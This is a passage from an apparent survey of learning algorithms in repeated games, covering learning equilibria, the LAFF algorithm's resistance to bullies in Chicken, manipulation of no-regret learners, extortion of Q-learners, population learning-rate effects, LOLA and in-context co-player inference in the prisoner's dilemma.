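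If bidders remember only the previous round, the second bidder can profit by repeating the bids 1, 1, 3. The low bids lead the first bidder to lower its bid to 2, and the second then wins with 3, earning an average of 2/3 per round. If bidders remember every round, a single mistake can permanently raise the first bidder's bid. Suppose the item is worth 7 to the first bidder and 3 to the second, and the second once bids 5 by mistake. The first bidder then bids 6 forever and earns 1 per round, although a bid of 3 would win and earn 4.

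Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the algorithm is a robust learning equilibrium, even with monitoring errors, if its memory grows without limit but it eventually forgets every round. Remembering the most recent half of all rounds satisfies both conditions. Deviators then can't profit from short memories, and no error has a permanent effect. The proof requires the errors to stop eventually, so it doesn't cover partners who explore forever. The algorithm needs no punishments, because the bidders settle on an equilibrium of the single auction.

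*Test-then-Punish* faces a similar choice about how much of the history to test. With a cumulative score, a player with a long honest record could deviate for a long time before being detected. The paper therefore also considers a test that divides the game into batches and uses only the latest one. This test works against arbitrary deviations, but for two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires batches of about 1.1 million rounds. If the plan involves random moves, repeating the test forever also makes a false alarm certain eventually. With discounting, the false alarm comes so late that it hardly affects payoffs. But because the punishment is permanent, the long-run average payoff would be the punishment payoff. A learning equilibrium based on such a test would need finite punishments, or false alarms that become rarer quickly enough.

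### When both players infer intentions

Even a very accurate test can fail to preserve cooperation if both players use one. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which chance reverses each intended move with known probability ε. The agents estimate whether a partner meant to defect and learn how that partner responds to earlier moves.

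An agent that looks at h rounds compares two explanations, that the partner intended to cooperate throughout or that it intended to defect. Let p be the estimated probability that a partner who has been cooperating intends to cooperate again in the next round. The agent can then attribute at most

k* = ⌊½ (h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε))⌋

defections to chance, where the brackets mean rounding down. With h = 5, this was two defections at every noise level in the table, which gives values from games between two such agents.

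| Noise ε | p | Probability of cooperative intentions for five rounds | Cooperators whom the test would forgive | Defectors whom the test would forgive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 79.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 61.4% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 25.5% | 97.3% | 2.7% |

The test remained accurate at 15% noise, but the share of rounds with mutual cooperation fell to 25%. An accidental defection sometimes led an agent to retaliate, and its partner correctly recognised the retaliation as intentional. Each agent then expected less cooperation and retaliated more readily. When the agents played against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, their cooperation declined but did not suddenly collapse.

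Agents that learned more slowly scored higher. In shorter trials at 10% noise, agents that updated their estimates of each other every 50 rounds averaged 2.76 per round, where full cooperation earns 3, while agents that updated every 5 rounds averaged 1.93. Unlike L-TFT players, these agents had no way to tell each other that a hostile move was a punishment.

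## Opponents that commit or manipulate

Some opponents openly refuse to cooperate. If nothing will change such an opponent's behaviour, a learner that adapts to it does best by giving in, which benefits the opponent's designer. A bully strategy is a fixed strategy to which an adapting learner's best reply is to accept an unfair share.

### Giving in to a bully

In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari illustrate the problem with Chicken, using these payoffs:

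| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the column player always goes straight, the row player gets 0.25 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Any algorithm that learns best replies, such as Q-learning or fictitious play, will learn to swerve, and the column player will then get 1 in every round. If they took turns going straight, each would average 0.625. A designer who expects to meet an adaptive algorithm therefore has good reason to deploy a bully that always goes straight.

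An algorithm could insist on taking turns whatever its opponent did. That would remove the reward for bullying, but the algorithm would score less than it could against some opponents. Against an opponent that always swerves, for example, a player who alternates averages 0.75, while one who always goes straight gets 1. DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly") to adapt to most opponents without giving anyone a reason to bully it.

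### How LAFF decides whom to follow

LAFF plays repeated two-player matrix games in which both players know all the payoffs. They also see a public random signal, so they can take turns by flipping a shared coin. LAFF only has to learn what kind of opponent it faces. DiGiovanni and Tewari consider three classes:

- **Bounded-memory opponents** follow a fixed rule that depends only on the last K rounds. The theory requires every action to keep some probability, so this class includes slightly noisy versions of bullies and of tit-for-tat.
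- **Followers** learn the best reply once the other player's strategy has settled. Some accept any terms, while others accept only a fair share.
- **Adversarial opponents** may do anything, so LAFF aims only for its own minimax payoff against them.

LAFF has four sub-algorithms, called experts, for these opponents. The Conditional Follower uses a form of Q-learning to find the best reply. The Bully Leader commits to whichever enforceable plan is best for LAFF, and the Egalitarian Leader commits to the egalitarian point, as far as it can enforce that point. Both leaders punish departures from their plan when necessary. The Conditional Maximin expert plays the strategy that guarantees LAFF its minimax payoff.

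LAFF tries the experts in a fixed order, starting with the one that could earn the most reward. It moves to the next expert when its average reward with the current one falls further below a target than chance and the time spent learning could explain.

| Order | Expert | Target | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Bully Leader's payoff | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Bully Leader's payoff | 1 |
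| 3 | Conditional Follower | Egalitarian share | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Egalitarian share | 0.625 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | Minimax payoff | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None, because it is the last | – |

The Conditional Follower appears three times because the best reply to a bounded-memory opponent may be worth more than bullying, less than bullying but more than an equal share, or less than both.

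Two of the experts could reward a bully, so each includes a test for exploitation. The Conditional Follower regularly compares its average reward with a fairness threshold V, which DiGiovanni and Tewari set to the egalitarian share in their experiments. If the average is too low for slow learning to explain, the expert stops following and plays as the Egalitarian Leader would, and it does the same whenever LAFF returns to it. If the Conditional Maximin expert finds that the opponent is getting about its egalitarian share or more, this expert also switches to egalitarian play for the rest of the game.

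Suppose LAFF plays Chicken against a bully who always goes straight. The Conditional Follower learns to swerve, averages about 0.25 and fails its test. It then follows the coin, swerving in half the rounds and going straight in the other half. LAFF goes on to try the remaining experts, but the last one also detects the exploitation and returns to the coin for good. The bully gets 1 when LAFF swerves and 0 when they crash, so its long-run average is 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have averaged by taking turns. LAFF needs no extra punishment, because a player who goes straight out of turn causes a crash.

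LAFF averages only 0.125 against this bully, half of what it would get by giving in. Resisting helps LAFF only if it influences which algorithms other designers choose, so they have to know about LAFF's policy before deploying them.

### Low regret for LAFF and no profit for bullies

The first half of the theorem about LAFF concerns regret, which here means the difference between LAFF's total reward and a benchmark that depends on the opponent. The benchmark is the value of the best reply against a bounded-memory opponent, and LAFF's minimax payoff against an adversarial one. Against a follower, it is the Bully Leader's payoff if the follower accepts any terms, and LAFF's egalitarian share if the follower insists on fairness.

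With high probability, LAFF's regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), as it does for the same kind of Q-learning in a one-player problem. Average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds. LAFF records recent signals as well as actions, so the number of situations it has to distinguish grows quickly with the memory length K. With two actions per player, the number is 64 for K = 1 and 16,384 for K = 3.

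This half applies only to acceptable opponents. It excludes a bounded-memory opponent if the best reply to it is worth less than the fairness threshold. It also excludes an adversarial opponent whose payoff against LAFF's safe strategy exceeds a level slightly below its egalitarian share. LAFF can't both guarantee low regret against these opponents and avoid rewarding them.

The second half is that bullies have linear regret. If a bounded-memory opponent offers LAFF clearly less than the threshold and would profit from LAFF's safe strategy, the opponent's total reward falls short of any target above its egalitarian share by an amount proportional to T, so its long-run average can't noticeably exceed that share. This holds because either LAFF settles on one of the two leaders, which never give the opponent more than its egalitarian share, or one of the tests detects the exploitation early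 enough to leave most of the game for egalitarian play. This half requires an enforceable egalitarian plan.

This is not enough for a learning equilibrium, because the theorem rules out gains only for bounded-memory bullies. An opponent could in principle gain by changing its behaviour as LAFF switches experts. DiGiovanni and Tewari found it unclear how to characterise the best reply to an algorithm that adapts to so many opponents, so they tested LAFF in a tournament.

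### LAFF in a tournament

Eight algorithms played each other in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with 50 trials per game. Besides LAFF, the pool included a bully, Q-learning, fictitious play and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. It also included S++ and Manipulator, two earlier algorithms that switch between leading and following. Many of the games were asymmetric, so it mattered which side an algorithm played. The table shows some of the average rewards, with player 1's reward first:

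| Player 1 | Against LAFF | Against Bully | Against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 |
| Bully | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 |
| Q-learning | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 |

LAFF was in equilibrium with itself in this pool, meaning that a player facing LAFF did best by using it too. The bully did much worse than LAFF against LAFF, getting 0.61 as either player, compared with 0.91 or 0.85 against Q-learning. But M-Qubed, also in the pool, got 0.76 against LAFF as player 1 and 0.72 as player 2, only 0.01 and 0.02 less than LAFF itself. With margins this small, an algorithm outside the pool might break the equilibrium. The rewards are also averages over the 11 games, while a learning equilibrium has to hold in each game separately, so a player might still gain by switching from LAFF in a particular game.

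Bully and Q-learning were also in equilibrium. No other algorithm in the pool does better against Bully than Q-learning, and Bully does no better against any other opponent. This equilibrium has a slightly higher total reward than two LAFF players, but each designer would rather supply Bully. If both do, they get 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that designers could agree on LAFF more easily, because both play the same role.

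In three of the 11 games, LAFF had linear regret against Q-learning and against the forgiving tit-for-tat player, which is worse than the theorem guarantees. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the thresholds for changing experts are hard to set and that the guarantees may need more rounds to hold. They also acknowledge that LAFF is stricter than it needs to be. It punishes opponents for giving it too little even when they gain nothing by doing so, and its single fairness threshold could prevent it from cooperating with an algorithm that has a different but reasonable standard of fairness.

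### Is it cooperative to bully a follower?

LAFF resists bullies, but it also bullies Q-learners. A Q-learner playing as player 2 got a reward of 0.66 against LAFF, compared with 0.74 against another Q-learner. As player 1, it got 0.71 against LAFF, compared with 0.83 against another Q-learner. The players' combined reward hardly changed, so LAFF mostly transferred reward from the Q-learner to itself.

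Whether bullying a follower counts as cooperation depends on the measure. In Chicken, it gives LAFF 1 and the follower 0.25. The total is 1.25, the same as when they take turns, but the minimum falls from 0.625 to 0.25, so bullying is worse by the egalitarian measure but not by the total. The definition of a learning equilibrium doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify how an algorithm should treat outsiders.

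Bullying gives followers an incentive to change. Against LAFF, a Q-learner's designer could gain 0.06 or 0.08 per round by switching to LAFF. If LAFF offered every follower an equal share, designers would have less reason to switch, and real bullies could keep exploiting Q-learners. But a follower isn't trying to exploit anyone, and would have learned to take turns if LAFF had led it to. LAFF reserves fair terms for players who insist on them, so it cooperates less broadly than an algorithm that offers them to everyone.

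### How to manipulate a no-regret learner

No-regret learners are followers too. The regret defined in the section on equilibrium for learning algorithms is also known as external regret, to distinguish it from swap regret. If the learner plays bᵢ in round i, the opponent plays xᵢ, and u is the learner's payoff, the two measures after n rounds are

external regret = max over b of (1/n) Σ [u(b, xᵢ) − u(bᵢ, xᵢ)],

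swap regret = max over f of (1/n) Σ [u(f(bᵢ), xᵢ) − u(bᵢ, xᵢ)].

The rule f replaces each action with a fixed alternative. It can replace every action with the same one, so low swap regret implies low external regret.

Hartline shows that every no-regret learner learns the best reply to an opponent that commits to playing the same strategy in every round. The most the opponent can earn by committing to such a strategy, which may randomize between actions, is its Stackelberg value. In Chicken this is 1, the bully's payoff.

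An opponent that varies its play can get even more from some learners. Hartline's example has payoffs equivalent to those below, with a small bonus set here to 0.1. The strategic player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Down, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the strategic player −2. If it plays Up often enough to make Right the best reply, its losses from Up cancel its gains from Down. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0, which it gets by always playing Up.

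Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The strategic player plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. In the second half, Left loses 1 per round, so Right takes the lead after 50 rounds. Middle is the best reply to Down, but it needs all 500 rounds to recover its earlier losses. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the strategic player averages about 0.9 per round instead of 0.

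The learner's total is about 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no external regret. But it has high swap regret, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned it 450 more points, or 0.45 per round. The same manipulation also works on common no-regret algorithms such as exponential weights, which gives actions with higher past totals a higher probability.

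### Why low swap regret prevents manipulation

We can see why a no-swap-regret learner is safe from this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds when the learner played Right, for example, the strategic player used some mixture of Up and Down. Right must be a best reply to that mixture, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action. The strategic player's average payoff in those rounds is therefore no more than it could get by committing to the same mixture. The same holds for the learner's other actions, so the strategic player's overall average can't exceed its Stackelberg value.

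When swap regret is small but not zero, Hartline's bound allows the strategic player an extra payoff proportional to the regret. The constant of proportionality depends on the game and can be large. In one of his examples, the learner loses ε by choosing the wrong action, and a swap regret of r lets the other player gain as much as r/ε. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.001, the gain can reach 0.1 per round.

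Hartline calls a learner manipulable if some opponent can earn noticeably more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. By this standard, a learner that always yields to a bully in Chicken is not manipulable, because the bully gets exactly its Stackelberg value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a non-manipulable learner can't sustain cooperation, even with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. A player who commits to a fixed probability of cooperating gets at most −2, its Stackelberg value, because the other player's best reply is always to defect. Mutual cooperation would give that player −1, which is more than the standard allows.

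This is an advantage for some purposes. When competing sellers cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Hartline discusses proposals for regulators to check pricing data for low swap regret, which would be evidence that the sellers' algorithms compete.

### Manipulating two learners together

With more than one learner, low swap regret no longer prevents manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* shows this with a matching game. A strategic player chooses 0 or 1 in each round, and two learners try to guess its choice. Each learner gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, and the strategic player gets a payoff of 1 if the two guesses differ.

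Both learners use the same no-swap-regret algorithm and see the same choices, so they always have the same probability p of guessing 1. They draw their guesses independently, so the guesses differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2.

If the strategic player flips a fair coin in every round, one number usually gets ahead by chance, typically by about 100 after 10,000 rounds. Both learners then lean towards that number and agree more often. If the strategic player alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets ahead by more than one, so p stays near 1/2 and the guesses differ about half the time. No fixed strategy does as well as alternating. The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, but a rough calculation gives about 0.015. The advantage doesn't shrink as the game gets longer, so the learners are jointly manipulable.

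The learners lose nothing from this manipulation, since they guess correctly about half the time in either case. The paper's objection is that the manipulation makes the game harder to reason about. In its example, sellers on an online marketplace may not know exactly how the owner makes its profit. If the owner has nothing to gain from changing its behaviour over time, the sellers face a much simpler problem.

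The paper also gives algorithms that prevent joint manipulation while keeping each learner's swap regret low. All the learners must use them together, and in every round they compute a Nash equilibrium of a constructed game. The paper proves that a fast general method is unlikely to exist. In its proof, a strategic player can gain as much as a learner would by changing its current action. The learners can prevent this gain only by playing close to a Nash equilibrium of their own game, so a fast method would find such equilibria quickly, which theorists doubt is possible.

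### Regret that allows for cooperation

Policy regret, unlike external regret, doesn't penalise tit-for-tat, but earlier versions compare the learner only with fixed policies and restrict how opponents may react. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues propose repeated policy regret, which allows the alternative strategy to react to the history and to change over time. For a learner using π against opponents using ρ, it is

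R = max over σ of V(σ, ρ) − V(π, ρ),

where V is the learner's total expected payoff over T rounds. The opponents keep the same rules ρ, but their actions change when σ changes the history.

In their prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation is again the best reply to tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat players have almost no repeated policy regret. But low regret does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect have no regret either, since neither could earn more against an opponent who never cooperates.

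Minimising this regret is possible only if the alternative strategy σ changes slowly and both σ and the opponents have imperfect memories. This excludes grim trigger, for example, because a single defection affects its play forever.

Liu and colleagues' simplest efficient method evaluates strategy changes in only one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee holds only if history never changes any action's probability by more than a factor of 8/7. For example, a player's probability of cooperating in a given round could vary only between about 47% and 53% depending on history. That response is far too weak to make cooperation worthwhile in their dilemma. Another of their methods allows stronger reciprocity, including a noisy version of tit-for-tat, but it requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. It also tracks every possible recent history, and two players with two actions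 each have about a million possible histories of ten rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested the one-round method in Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, minimising the regret helped the players reach the better outcome, where both hunt the stag. But a player whose partner hunts the stag does best by joining in, so the players only had to coordinate. The experiment doesn't show that the method can sustain cooperation when a player would gain by defecting.

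### Partners that no learner can satisfy

Some restriction on opponents is unavoidable. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated matrix game, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

For example, suppose a learner and its partner each choose A, B or "wait" in every round. Each gets 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The partner has a favourite action, A or B. It plays "wait" until the learner has played that action for a certain number of rounds in a row, then plays it for as long as the learner does. The learner doesn't know the favourite action or the number of rounds.

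While the partner waits, the learner gets no new information, so a learner that doesn't randomise follows a predictable sequence of moves. It can't settle on both A and B forever, so for at least one of them, say B, every run ends. Suppose the partner favours B and always demands a run of B one round longer than the learner's next one will be. The partner then waits forever, and the learner gets 0 in every round. A player who kept repeating B, whenever it started, would wait only a limited time and then get 1 in every round.

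Randomising can't fully solve the problem. The probabilities of ending with A forever and of ending with B forever add up to at most 1, so a suitable partner can keep the learner's chance of success to about 50% or less.

Here the learner can start cooperating at any point, but it always gives up too soon. Brafman and Tennenholtz's example poses a different difficulty, because its adversary never forgives an unlucky opening move.

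The partner in this example has to predict exactly when the learner will give up, and it gets 0 while it waits. A self-interested partner would have no reason to keep raising its demands. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest studying partners that adapt rationally to the learner's behaviour, instead of trying to cooperate with every conceivable partner.

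## Whether selfish learners come to reciprocate by themselves

Foolproof Cooperative Learning, L-TFT and LAFF are designed to reward cooperation and punish defection. If ordinary selfish learners came to reciprocate on their own, nobody would have to design punishments or agree on a cooperative target. But to form a cooperative learning equilibrium, they would still have to cooperate with copies of themselves and leave other players no reason to switch algorithms. Researchers have tested the first condition much more often than the second.

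### Q-learners that remember one round

A Q-learner can't reciprocate unless its choices can depend on what happened in the previous round. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, each learner's state consists of both players' last actions, so it learns separate values for cooperating and defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. The learners play a donation game, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, plus 2.

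Two learners can settle on a strategy if, after every outcome, the action it prescribes has a strictly higher discounted value than the alternative. Their estimates converge to these values if they start close enough. The table gives the conditions when exploration is rare, where γ is the discount factor.

| Strategy | When it cooperates | Stable if | With b = 2, c = 1 | With b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
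| Always defect | Never | Always | Always | Always |
| Grim trigger | After mutual cooperation only | γ > c/b | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both players made the same move | γ > c/(b − c) | Never | γ > 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | After the partner cooperated | Never | Never | Never |

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both players cooperate again. The defector saves c at once and loses b − c in the next round. With b = 2 and c = 1, both amounts are 1, so the defector gains overall under any discounting, as with a punishment length of 1.

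Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. Suppose a learner's partner plays tit-for-tat, with b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now but makes the partner cooperate in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The partner's next move depends only on the learner's current one, so cooperating is better after any of the four outcomes of the previous round. The learner therefore comes to cooperate even after its partner has defected, when tit-for-tat would defect. Once it cooperates unconditionally, its partner can defect without losing the learner's cooperation. With γ = 0.4, the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth only 0.8, less than the 1 the learner gives up, so the learner does best by always defecting.

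Two patient tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium. But Q-learners explore, so they also learn that retaliating after a defection earns less than cooperating.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) had already identified the same three stable strategies among those with one round of memory that don't randomise. There are others with two rounds of memory. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) describes one, a delayed grim trigger that depends only on the round before last. In the dilemma with prison sentences, it needs a discount factor above about 0.71 instead of 0.5, because the punishment arrives a round later.

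Exploration can also undermine grim trigger. If two players are defecting and both happen to cooperate in the same round, cooperation resumes. A very patient learner may therefore keep cooperating so that cooperation resumes when its partner cooperates by accident. With b = 5, c = 1 and 1% exploration, grim trigger is stable only for discount factors between about 0.20 and 0.985. The simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* used a discount factor of 0.999, and the learners adopted win-stay, lose-shift.

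These learners started out defecting after every outcome, which is itself a stable strategy. They escaped it because they updated their values from small samples of play, in which cooperation sometimes looked better by chance. In Stag Hunt, a simpler game, larger samples kept the learners defecting. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which pairs of Q-learners reached high cooperation, again through win-stay, lose-shift, only if they learned slowly enough to retain past experience and gave enough weight to the future. So self-play can produce cooperation, but whether it does depends on the payoffs and on the learner's settings, which the designer chooses.

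#### Cooperation without reciprocity

Some Q-learners cooperate without any memory. In the one-shot donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, defecting is always the better action, but two identical learners with optimistic starting values can cooperate most of the time if they explore in fewer than about 29% of rounds. If they explore more, this kind of cooperation disappears. While both cooperate, they rarely try defecting, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. When it overtakes their estimate for cooperating, both start to defect, the estimate for defecting quickly falls, and they return to cooperation.

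In a game with changing states, defection can lower a player's later payoffs even if the other player never retaliates. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* considers a game where a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other receives 5 in a rich state or 2 in a poor one. Any defection puts the players in the poor state for the next round, and mutual cooperation brings them back. A player who defects once against a partner who always cooperates saves 1 now and loses 3 in the next round. Unconditional cooperation is therefore stable for discount factors above 1/3.

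#### How to extort a Q-learner

These results concern what two Q-learners settle on. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* doesn't test whether a player would gain by using another algorithm, but in the donation game a player would. Suppose a deviator never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates. With b = 2 and c = 1, each time the Q-learner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round. If its discount factor is above 5/6, its best reply is to always cooperate. Q-learning can find that reply because the deviator's rule is fixed and depends only on the previous round.

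In terms of prison sentences, the deviator then averages −0.6 and the Q-learner −1.8. The folk theorem allowed this same lopsided division in the first section. Two cooperating Q-learners would get −1 each, so the deviator gains by switching.

Game theorists call this kind of bully strategy extortion. The deviator rewards its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the benefit. To do this, it has to cooperate with a probability above c/(γb), which is below 1 whenever γ > c/b. A learner patient enough to sustain grim trigger is therefore also worth extorting.

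### Fast and slow learners in a population

Wolfe and Plotkin studied learners that each play against a whole population. Each learner uses a reactive strategy, cooperating with probability p (reciprocity) after its partner cooperated and with probability q (forgiveness) after its partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a learner responds to its partner. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a learner that always cooperates or always defects.

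If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's average payoff is therefore

b·x₂ − c·x₁ = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁.

Cooperating more raises player 1's payoff if r₂ is above c/b and lowers it if r₂ is below c/b.

The main simulations used b = 1 and c = 1/2, and started 2,500 learners with random strategies. At every step, each learner adjusted p and q in the direction that most steeply raised its average payoff against the whole population, by an amount that depended on its learning rate. The population ended up always defecting when every learner had a rate of 0.2, but moved towards generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39. Generous tit-for-tat nearly always cooperates after cooperation and forgives about half of all defections, and payoffs in this population came close to those of full cooperation.

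#### Why unequal rates help

In the random starting population, r averages 0, so everyone gains by cooperating less. The fast learners quickly lose both reciprocity and forgiveness. The slow learners then face mostly defectors. Against defectors, a player rarely has any cooperation to return, so its reciprocity hardly affects its payoff, but forgiveness still lowers its payoff a great deal. In a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. The slow learners therefore lose most of their forgiveness but keep much of their reciprocity, and end up close to tit-for-tat.

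Once everyone has stopped forgiving, the outcome depends on how much reciprocity is left. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if the average of (b·r − c)(r + 1) over the population is positive, and forgiveness stays at its minimum, everyone moves to tit-for-tat. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, with the payoffs Wolfe and Plotkin use, each tit-for-tat player contributes about 1 to the sum and each defector about −0.5, so cooperation spreads if more than a third of the players use tit-for-tat.

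Forgiveness rises above its minimum once enough partners reciprocate, because it then increases a learner's payoff. In the simulations, the population then moved towards generous tit-for-tat, but Wolfe and Plotkin have not proved this part of the process.

They also changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. Switching everyone to the same, sufficiently low rate still led to cooperation in a population that had started with unequal rates, and switching to unequal rates still led to defection in one that had started with equal rates. The difference in rates matters early on, while there is still reciprocity to preserve.

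#### Recovery after a disturbance

Generous tit-for-tat has r = c/b exactly, so its partners get the same payoff whether they cooperate or defect, which makes it a resting point for learning. But if everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, r falls below c/b, and everyone gains by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all players are displaced to the same strategy in this way and share a learning rate that isn't too high, they never return. With unequal rates, the slow learners again keep their reciprocity while forgiveness falls, and they bring the others back. In simulations with random disturbances, 500 for each case, reciprocity always recovered when learning rates were unequal and never when they were equal.

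Cooperation in self-play therefore depends on differences between the copies, which a designer could create by having each copy draw its learning rate at random. It also depends on population size. Groups of ten had mixed results, while groups of 1,000 nearly always reached the same outcome for given payoffs and variation in learning rates. In a large population, small random errors in the updates can substitute for unequal learning rates, but two noisy learners on their own still end up defecting.

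*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reports a less stable outcome when learners choose among 100 reactive strategies instead of gradually adjusting one. With b = 5 and c = 1, the population moved from constant defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, though cooperation stayed close to 100%.

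#### Would anyone switch?

Wolfe and Plotkin didn't test a player who uses a different learning rule. As long as the others play generous tit-for-tat, a deviator gets the same payoff whatever it does. But the others continue to learn, and a deviator might lead them to a strategy it can exploit. This is easy in a two-player game. Against the extorter above, a gradient learner moves towards unconditional cooperation because r₂ (0.6) exceeds c/b (0.5). In a population of 2,500, a single extorter has little influence because it accounts for only a tiny part of each learner's average payoff.

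The learning rates pose another problem. At first, players gain by cooperating less, so a player who learns faster gains more. One player's choice of rate hardly affects the population, but if everyone chose the same fast rate, cooperation would collapse. These early gains don't rule out a learning equilibrium, which depends only on long-run averages.

### Shaping how the other player learns

The learners so far ignore the effect of their own behaviour on what their partners learn next. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed an algorithm, LOLA, that takes this effect into account. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of their strategies. An ordinary gradient learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead raises

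V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a selfish opponent is about to take, η is its learning rate, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. That step depends on θ₁, so player 1 can influence it. In the donation game, the opponent moves towards cooperation if player 1's reciprocity exceeds c/b, and towards defection otherwise. An ordinary learner's update leaves out this benefit of reciprocating, but LOLA's update includes it.

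In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary gradient learners each ended up with a payoff of about −2, while two LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised that tit-for-tat emerged. LOLA has no term for the other player's welfare and no instruction to punish, so its agents cooperate out of self-interest. The basic version needs access to the opponent's parameters, but a later version in the LOLA paper estimates them from the opponent's actions.

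Foerster and his colleagues asked whether a player would switch learning rules, and cited Brafman and Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium as related work. They compared ordinary gradient learning, LOLA, and a second-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gained by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, but gained nothing more by moving to the second-order version. They suggested that two LOLA players are in a stable equilibrium among learning rules that use local gradients. But they compared only three rules, and in a learning equilibrium a player must also gain nothing by switching to a fixed strategy, such as extortion, or to an algorithm that plans far ahead.

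In self-play, each LOLA player also wrongly assumes that the other learns naively, although both are trying to shape each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to change its opponent without adapting in return. As a result, LOLA can move players away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

### Learning to adapt within a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues got agents to cooperate without giving them any information about how their opponents learn. The agents are neural networks that receive the whole history of the current game. Such networks can learn in context, meaning they adapt to an opponent during a game while their weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights between games.

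The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. The payoffs were the prison sentences, counted as negative numbers, plus 2, so mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced, and it maximised only its own reward.

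The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and with a second method that trained a network to predict the course of the game, used it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and made actions with better simulated results more likely. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if they could see who their opponent was or trained only with another learner.

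Weis and colleagues explain the result in four steps and tested each one:

1. **Varied partners teach agents to adapt.** They trained agents only against the random fixed strategies. Within a single game, these agents worked out what kind of strategy they faced and moved to the best reply.
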